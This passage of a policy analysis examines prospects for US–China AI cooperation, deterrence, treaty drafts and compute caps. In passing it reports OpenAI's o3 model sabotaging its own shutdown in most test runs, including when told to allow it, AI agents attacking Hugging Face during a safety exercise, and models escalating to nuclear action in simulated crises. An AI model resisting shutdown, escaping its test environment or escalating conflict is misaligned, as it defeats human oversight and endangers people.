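Two studies from 2025 systematically examined where the two countries could cooperate. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which the countries already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or kind of regulation each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how much the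 countries' positions overlapped on each topic, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
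| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The agreement is strongest on ordinary product safety and weaker on the dangers that motivate the ambitious proposals. On chemical and biological weapons, American officials asked how much an AI system would help someone build one beyond what that person could already find online. A Chinese state think tank also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the topic as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but far more in the American ones.

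They recommend a different forum for each type of topic. The two governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Standards bodies would work on reliability and adversarial testing for commercial products, and the industry group that develops labels for AI-generated content would consider bringing in Chinese companies. Track 2 talks would cover newer ideas such as compute thresholds and model registration.

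The findings are now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's defunct order on AI. China's official risk framework now covers weapons and loss of control, so the two countries may be closer on some dangerous capabilities than they were in 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the topics the countries agree on are not necessarily the ones where talks would do the most good. Reliable chatbots, for instance, are an easy subject, but discussing them would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

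*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four risks of rivals doing safety research together: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. The paper assesses four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Example | Main dangers of sharing |
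|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger AI or plants a back door |
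| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | The tests reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio, judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. These are opinions, not measurements, but they create a problem for the modest agendas, because Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all put testing methods near the centre of the exchange, and testing falls under evaluations, one of the two riskier areas.

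RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples of the risk. A developer could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack. Even interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips. Sheehan suggests discussing the general approach to testing when the details are too dangerous to share. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident would be even safer, and is necessary for the incident channel anyway.

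Work on verification matters most for any larger agreement. American and Chinese scientists could work out together how to confirm the size of a training run without either government having to accept a limit on training. Both governments would then have a tool they trusted if they later wanted a limit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing this work in the open and paying people who find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide a back door in the tool.

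### Would small steps prevent a catastrophe?

Campaigners for a joint limit object that none of this would stop a catastrophe. Parallel measures would not end the race, so a laboratory could adopt its rival's best test for loss of control, get a worrying result and carry on. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case governments would need to adapt quickly. That would be hard if even these modest measures take a year or two to set up.

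His supporters can answer that an unsigned treaty doesn't prevent a catastrophe either. Some accidents also come more from carelessness than from rivalry. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face this summer during a safety exercise, and isolating the test better might have prevented it without any concession from China. If Chinese laboratories learned from that mistake, everyone would be a little safer.

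The charge is fair against anyone who offers parallel measures as a complete solution, but Sheehan does not. Most of these measures would also be useful under a treaty, so the charge is a poor reason to refuse them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for now was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. A government is unlikely to sign a cap without first having that conversation.

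### Would only the United States comply?

Opponents of any deal think that even a well-designed limit would leave the United States worse off. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They say that American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from a rule that slowed everyone else while it secretly sped up.

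Opponents of any deal also argue that inspectors would have little to inspect, because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign without any visible change in a country's stock of AI. They point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as evidence that democracies often fail to punish cheating even when they detect it.

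Instead of a deal, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China what it needs to build advanced AI, including chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. They also want American companies to go "as quickly as possible".

The argument about unequal compliance is serious, because American companies have to worry about courts, journalists and whistleblowers, and Chinese companies mostly do not. But it is an argument against a treaty without good verification. How much a cheat could gain depends on how much computing power it could hide, which is a practical question about chips and data centres.

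Other parts of the case are weaker. Dodge and Hochberg say China strongly prefers international arms control on AI, but the main Chinese texts call for more data centres and don't propose any limit on capability. Dodge and Hochberg also say computing power can't be inspected or capped, yet their own plan requires Washington to know where advanced chips are and who is renting them, anywhere in the world. They concede that enforcement has serious gaps, with servers being smuggled and Chinese customers renting American chips through the cloud. If those gaps make a treaty impossible to enforce, they also make denying China computing power less effective, and a government that learned to close them would be better able to verify compliance with a treaty.

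Racing also does nothing about loss of control in an American laboratory. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They treat this as a reason to stop such systems from spreading. But the model was American, and denying chips to China would not have made it any more obedient. (The part of their paper with this example, and with most of the argument about verification, was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude, as a note at the end says.)

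Probably the best argument for keeping America's lead is that it gives the country time to work on safety. A country a year ahead could stop for six months to test a dangerous system and still be in front. But this works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. Trump says he won't slow down, and American companies are also racing one another.

Chris McGuire wants to preserve as much of the US lead as possible, but he has also proposed modest constraints on both sides. He told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported. He was judging what the two governments would accept rather than what would be desirable. His estimate still looks reasonable, since neither government has published anything more ambitious since the summit. What they would accept could change with politics in either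 country, but Dodge and Hochberg's objection would stand even if both presidents wanted a treaty.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

Some strategists think the two countries could restrain each other through threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

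Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect that a country would rather attack a rival's attempt to build superintelligence than let it succeed. Katzke and Futerman count such attacks among the dangers of a race, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of them restrains both sides. The attacker could begin by spying on the project and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. Since each country knows that the other can do this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI powers are already roughly in this situation. They recommend making it more stable by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack. They also want to keep dangerous AI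 from terrorists and to strengthen American chipmaking.

Deterrence has an advantage over a treaty, because it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other or sign anything, and it doesn't need a Senate vote. But it doesn't protect the American lead. If the threat works, China can hold back the United States just as the United States can hold back China, which is the outcome Dodge and Hochberg want to avoid.

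The comparison with nuclear weapons also has several flaws. A missile launch is easy to see, while a government watching a rival's data centre would have to guess whether a training run was about to produce something decisive. A wrong guess could mean acting after the system already exists, or starting a war over an ordinary product. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the developer can restore a copy of the model and start again.

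Accidents would make mutual threats of sabotage more dangerous. If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese data centre while both countries were threatening each other's projects, Beijing could easily have mistaken the accident for a deliberate first attack. So a policy of deterrence would need agreed definitions and a working incident channel at least as much as a treaty would.

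Governments could also prepare for advanced AI without threatening its developers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States neither try to win the race nor restrict it. Instead, the country would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through the transition however events unfolded. It could start without China's agreement. Better defences would help against a hostile state or a limited accident, but few people who fear superintelligence believe that a country could survive losing control of it.

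## A bilateral AI arms control treaty

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a draft AI arms control treaty, so the existing drafts come from campaigners and researchers. Few are strictly bilateral, and most are meant for many countries, with the United States and China as the two essential members. The drafters disagree about whether a treaty should ban the most dangerous work as soon as it takes effect or let companies continue until tests find a serious danger.

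### A Narrow Path: a ban from the start

Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, want the ban to come first. They wrote the plan for ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded. Its aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence (in the research sense, as throughout this section) for 20 years. In what they call Phase 0, each country would adopt four main rules:

- Nobody may build AI systems that improve other AI systems.
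- Nobody may build systems that can escape the environment they run in.
- Developers must make sure that a model's abilities are bounded and predictable, and make a valid safety case before they deploy it.
- Developers need a licence for any model above a certain size.

In Phase 1, governments would create international institutions so that neither rivalry between states nor a rogue developer could undo the national rules. Phase 2 is research into powerful AI that people can control.

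The Phase 0 rules would apply without anyone having to show that a particular system was dangerous. National regulators, free from political control, would enforce them and could stop a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut models down.

When ControlAI posted the plan online, one reader objected that its rule against AI improving AI would be too unpopular to enact or, in a milder form, too weak to help. ControlAI replied that the rule covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. But a reader pointed out that this includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The rule would also outlaw the self-training model that Zhipu is planning.

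ControlAI has since explained how it hopes to get a treaty in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which asks individual countries to pass the group's measures at home first and then build pressure for an international agreement. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That may be true, but the first country to legislate would still bear the burden alone while it waited for the others, which is the problem a treaty is supposed to solve.

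### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a pause if tests find a danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a treaty that would let AI development continue until it came too close to loss of control. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on "if-then commitments", an idea from a paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Under such a commitment, a party promises what it will do if tests find a particular dangerous ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions.

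| Obligation | Trigger | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model during development, with access to its inner workings | Training compute above a set threshold | AI safety institutes or other public bodies |
| Audits of the developer's security and management | The same threshold | Accredited private auditors |
| A pause in the model's development | The institutes find an unacceptable risk | The governments that signed the treaty |
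| Reports on how much computing power customers use | Applies at all times | Cloud companies |
| Monitoring of chip sales and data centres | Applies at all times | Governments, perhaps with international inspectors |

An unacceptable risk could come from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. The safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set the compute threshold and revise it. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply the treaty to military models as well as civilian ones. They also reject the exemption that several other proposals make for an international research institute.

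This treaty would be easier to sign than ControlAI's, because neither country would have to stop anything immediately. But it depends on institutes that have little power. The American one, CAISI, cannot block a release. China has no official institute, although Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

The institutes would also have trouble deciding when a risk was unacceptable. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A bad result can also be ambiguous, because a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help an amateur build a weapon. American and Chinese officials could disagree about the same results, with a very valuable product at stake.

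The two countries might not even see the same test results, because the most revealing tests need access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models from its own country. Each government would then have to accept the other's judgement of its own companies, and each would have an obvious reason to be lenient.

The wording also leaves unclear what happens when tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause applies when the institutes determine that the model does pose one. A developer could therefore claim the right to continue while a rival government claimed that it had to stop. A real treaty would have to settle this, because inconclusive results are likely to be common.

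### Narrower deals, and limits on military AI

Other proposals for a US–China deal are less detailed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that a July essay called for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, as part of a wider deal among the major powers, so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This is closer to a coordinated pause than to traditional arms control.

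*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a much smaller proposal. The two countries would agree on what counts as a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, and report any such incident within about 72 hours. They would report only events that had already happened, so neither country would have to limit what it builds. The article argues that states almost always begin with practical steps like this and negotiate larger arrangements later.

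A treaty could instead limit how armed forces use AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI arms control as diplomatic limits on applications that seriously threaten public safety, deterrence or the balance of power. The paper offers no treaty text but lists three recommendations from earlier researchers. Countries would ban autonomous weapons from being used without human involvement, agree on how to describe degrees of autonomy, and be more open about the weapons they have and plan. The armed forces would have to comply, while most commercial AI development could continue as before.

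Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. Old models in a simulation are weak evidence about how a real army would use AI. Still, neither government wants its own software to start a war, so a rule on military use has a clearer shared purpose than a limit on commercial models.

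Even so, Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. For now they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of a treaty often point out that Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear weapons while they were enemies. Fujimoto and Benz take three objections to this comparison from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. Warheads need large plants, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. Nuclear weapons changed over decades, so negotiators could spend years on a text without it going out of date.

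The objection about physical plants is weaker than it was in 2023, because companies now train frontier models in enormous data centres. But a finished model, unlike a warhead, is still easy to copy.

A bigger difference between missiles and AI is civilian use. No American business lost a product when the United States dismantled a missile, but a limit on frontier models would affect software that companies sell to millions of customers, and those companies would lobby against it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that traditional arms control, in which negotiators agree on a number of weapons and inspectors count them, therefore does not suit AI at all. They see the rivalry as a contest over industrial inputs such as chips, electricity and engineers.

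Dodge and Hochberg also argue that agreements to share a dangerous technology spread it instead of containing it. They cite President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. This example is a good reason to be careful about sharing AI as a reward for signing, but it is less relevant to a treaty that only limits what the parties build.

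The comparison with nuclear arms control is stronger when it comes to shared interests. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to like or trust each other to see that both would lose a nuclear war. Superintelligence could give rivals an even stronger common interest, since it might harm the country that built it without a war. But both governments would have to believe this, and the public record does not show that either does.

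Negotiators also limited things they could count in place of things they could not. The 1972 interim agreement between Washington and Moscow froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could see, but did not limit warheads. An AI treaty could similarly limit chips or data centres, but it would still need a reliable way to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing for AI that compares with the radiation detectors inspectors used to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same.

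The timing of nuclear arms control is less encouraging. In Fujimoto and Benz's short history, the United States first tried to lock in its nuclear advantage, and the main agreements with Moscow came only after much of the gap had closed. If AI follows the same course, a treaty will become more likely as Chinese models catch up. But if superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect, there may not be time to wait for that.

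Chemical weapons are probably a closer match. Private companies make and use many of the same chemicals that can go into weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans those chemicals only when they are intended for weapons, and it lets inspectors visit commercial plants. The convention is good evidence that governments can regulate a dual-use industry by treaty. But by the 1990s most armies had little use for poison gas, whereas the American and Chinese armed forces both expect to need advanced AI.

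### China's record on arms control

China accepts some forms of arms control. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and it admits international inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites and chemical plants. These commitments required China to give up fairly little, since the non-proliferation treaty recognises it as a nuclear power and sets no limit on its arsenal.

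China has been much less willing to discuss limits on its own nuclear weapons. It is estimated to have more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Beijing says the other two must make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. It has also said the difference in arsenal size leaves no fair basis for three-way talks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Reduction at Shenzhen Summit With Xi, Putin* (2026).

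A nuclear freeze would leave China with an arsenal roughly an eighth the size of the United States' or Russia's. Beijing would also object to a freeze on AI computing power that locked in a disadvantage, and its nuclear record suggests it might keep objecting for decades. China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country, so it has a reason to delay talks until it has more to bargain with, as does an AI developer that is catching up.

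China and the United States held arms control consultations in November 2023, their first in years. In July 2024, China suspended plans for another round. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had badly damaged the political atmosphere for such talks.

An AI treaty could be interrupted in the same way. It would need regular meetings, shared test results and probably inspections, and Beijing could suspend any of these over Taiwan, which came up again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons only four months after the suspension. During a dispute, Beijing seems to find it easier to make general promises than to continue the detailed technical talks that a treaty depends on.

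China's support at the United Nations for banning autonomous weapons is also more limited than it first sounds. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or making them. They also defined such weapons narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what its makers expected.

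Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so a ban on those terms would barely constrain China. In a 2022 paper, China kept the narrow definition for "unacceptable" weapons and proposed that countries regulate the rest. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while China abstained. China has therefore accepted the idea of a legal ban on some military AI, which matters for a treaty, but it has kept its freedom to build nearly everything an army might want.

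### What changed in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired nine months earlier. The three countries agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Kang reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism.

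China has shifted its position slightly, agreeing to three-way talks on nuclear dangers after long refusing three-way negotiations on arsenals. EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports that a White House statement and a Chinese Foreign Ministry declaration both contain this commitment. Bessent's reported understanding on military AI, from the same day, has no such text.

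The summit did not change the size of the nuclear arsenals. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp* reported that Trump brought no specific plan for cuts, and that after 80 minutes of talks it was unclear whether Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed to resume arms control negotiations. The three leaders jointly stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which all five recognised nuclear powers had already said in January 2022. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that officials had not expected much chance of a major deal.

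Tiền Phong reports that the leaders said almost nothing about AI in the three-way meeting. The summit's result resembles the incident channel more than an AI treaty, because the three countries agreed to discuss a danger without limiting the weapons that cause it. If China will not yet negotiate over nuclear arms, which Washington and Moscow began to limit by agreement in the 1970s, it is unlikely to accept binding limits on AI first.

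### How A Narrow Path might fare inside China

In June 2025, ControlAI and the research group Apart Research held an event at which participants looked for flaws in Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan. One archived entry, from Apart Research, found that states needed more incentives to sign and that the licensing rules were inequitable. Another examined how the plan would work inside China's party-state.

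The entry first considers the independent regulators. Chinese agencies follow the Communist Party's priorities and come under pressure from local governments and favoured companies. A regulator might agree to overlook part of one training run, then accept a weak safety test, until a laboratory was far past the limits. The entry suggests that a treaty should ask China for competence and openness instead of independence. Its example is the civilian nuclear industry, where Chinese agencies work under party-led ministries and still cooperate with international inspectors.

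Local officials might also protect a successful laboratory, because they gain from the investment and prestige it brings. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A treaty could require central enforcement and present foreign monitoring as technical assistance, which would be more tactful than telling Beijing that its local officials are unreliable.

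Companies might also hide things from the government. In the entry's hypothetical case, a laboratory trains several models below the licensing limit on grey-market chips and combines them into a more capable one. The entry cites Pinduoduo as an example of corporate evasion, since the shopping company's apps exploited weaknesses in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rivals.

Finally, the national leadership itself might break the treaty. China would have less reason to comply once it can make its own advanced chips, so American export controls could weaken a future treaty by pushing China to become self-sufficient. The entry proposes sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the profits from safe AI.

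This is one person's short project, and it relies on analogies with smog and shopping apps. China has only a few frontier laboratories, and the central government can watch them far more closely than it could watch thousands of factories. As an example of political interference, the entry itself cites Beijing's abrupt decision in 2020 to stop the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's financial regulation. A leadership with that much power could probably stop a training run as well.

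Enforcement inside China therefore depends mostly on whether the leadership wants it. According to the entry, an effective treaty with China is possible, and the United States and its leading laboratories may be the bigger obstacle at present. Trump's statements in Shenzhen fit that view.

### The fit score

The score below applies to a binding treaty that limits which frontier AI systems the two countries may build.

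| Test | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's stated position | 1 | Wants AI under human control and has not ruled out a bilateral treaty, but proposes no limit on capability and wants the UN to lead |
| The US administration's stated position | 0 | Rejects slowing or capping American development |
| Adoption in the United States | 0 | Needs two thirds of the senators voting |
| Lead and lag | 1 | Depends on whether the limits would preserve the American lead or let China close it |
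| **Total** | **2 out of 8** | |

Supporters of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could fairly object that this is too harsh. Their treaty would not slow anyone until tests found an unacceptable risk, so it does not contradict Trump's position as plainly as a ban does. His "moderate regulations" might even include the audits. An extra point would raise the total to 3. But the pause clause weakens the case for adding it, because an American president would have to promise in advance to stop an American company, possibly just as it was about to pull ahead.

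A treaty on military use would score much higher. If the two countries turned their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons into a treaty, that treaty could score 6, losing points only for the Senate vote. But it would do nothing to prevent a commercial laboratory from losing control of an AI system, because companies could go on building more powerful AI as they do now.

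## Joint limits on computing power

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on test results, which a developer can get only after at least partly training a model. A compute cap can apply before training begins, because a developer can estimate in advance how many operations a run will take. The main example, a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (in the research sense, as throughout this section). They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it.

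### Why proponents choose compute

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow most new chips from a handful of factories. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

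Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

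Any plan to count chips at the factory has to deal with Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Beijing would have to tolerate this for the island's most valuable industry.

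### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

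The upper limit is less than a tenth of the compute analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit for its V3 model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but nobody could legally train them much further. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take and training methods keep improving.

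Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and move it into a declared facility. It would also have to register the chips, with serial numbers where available. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape registration would be too slow for most banned runs. A cluster of 100,000 could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since an appendix to the draft allows about two years for finding the smallest clusters.

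The United States and China would run the agreement together, as the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that sets the detailed rules.

The need for consensus weakens inspections. A short-notice visit to a suspected secret data centre would need the Council's approval, so China and the United States could each block visits to sites on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it.

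Each government could still rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. If it found credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, the agreement would let it sabotage or even bomb the site as a last resort, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. In a serious dispute, the two countries would therefore depend on the kind of threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend.

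### How a fixed training cap loosens

Better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years after the cap began, a run of 10²⁴ operations would still comply with it but would produce the ability that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. That is nearly three times the level at which the House bill to ban superintelligence would pause development.

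*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of a little under three each year. The 95 percent range for the halving time ran from about five months to fourteen. Over three years, the compute needed would fall about 6-fold at the slow end of that range and about 150-fold at the fast end.

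| Rate of progress | Gain per year | What 10²⁴ operations can do after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 1.8 times | The work of 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI's figure | 3 times | The work of 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute needed halves every 5 months | 5.3 times | The work of 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

Negotiators could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they would have to lower the limit on unregistered chips at the same rate. With a threefold gain each year, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and eventually home computers.

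MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well. The parties would monitor or ban work on better general training methods, on training across scattered small clusters, and on improved AI chips and chipmaking methods. Applied work such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 AI researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. But some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group with ordinary hardware might find a better method without attracting attention. One good idea can also bring as much progress as years of steady work. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

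Progress might be slower under a cap than in the past, even if some banned research continued, because researchers often test new methods in large experiments that the cap would forbid. Still, a cap without any limit on research would probably need constant revision, and both governments would have to agree to each change.

A training cap also does little about models that already exist. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. If a model could already do much of the work of AI research, they think governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so this part of the plan probably needs the most rethinking.

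### What a cap on chips would do to each country

A cap could also limit how many chips each country holds, and its effects would then depend heavily on how many each country already has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18 percent or so was in the rest of the world.

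| Type of cap | United States (now 72) | China (now 10) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at China's level | 10 | 10 | The United States gives up 86 percent of its compute and China gives up none |
| Equal, at the US level | 72 | Up to 72 | The United States stops growing while China may grow sevenfold |
| Proportional, with both cutting by half | 36 | 5 | The United States keeps a lead of about seven to one |
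| Freeze at current holdings | 72 | 10 | Both stop growing, and the United States keeps the same lead |

Washington would almost certainly refuse to cap both countries' computing power at China's level. Such a cap would also leave the rest of the world with nearly twice as much compute as either country, so it couldn't remain bilateral for long.

An equal cap at the US level would give China room to expand its computing power but would change little there while export controls remain. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The cap would stop growth in US computing power immediately, while China might need many years to reach it.

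A proportional cap has a discouraging precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships to get below agreed limits. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Under a proportional cap on compute, China would have to accept a far worse ratio.

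### Rented and smuggled chips

Negotiators would have trouble agreeing on the starting figures. Epoch's 10 percent estimate covers compute that has ended up in China, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers worldwide have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, so China could be renting between 3 and 45 percent of them. These are bounds on what is possible, and the paper's main conclusion is that the real amount is unknown. Cloud companies don't publish the figure, if they track it at all.

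Estimates of smuggling are somewhat narrower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, not counting rented chips. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000. Trade records also point to smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

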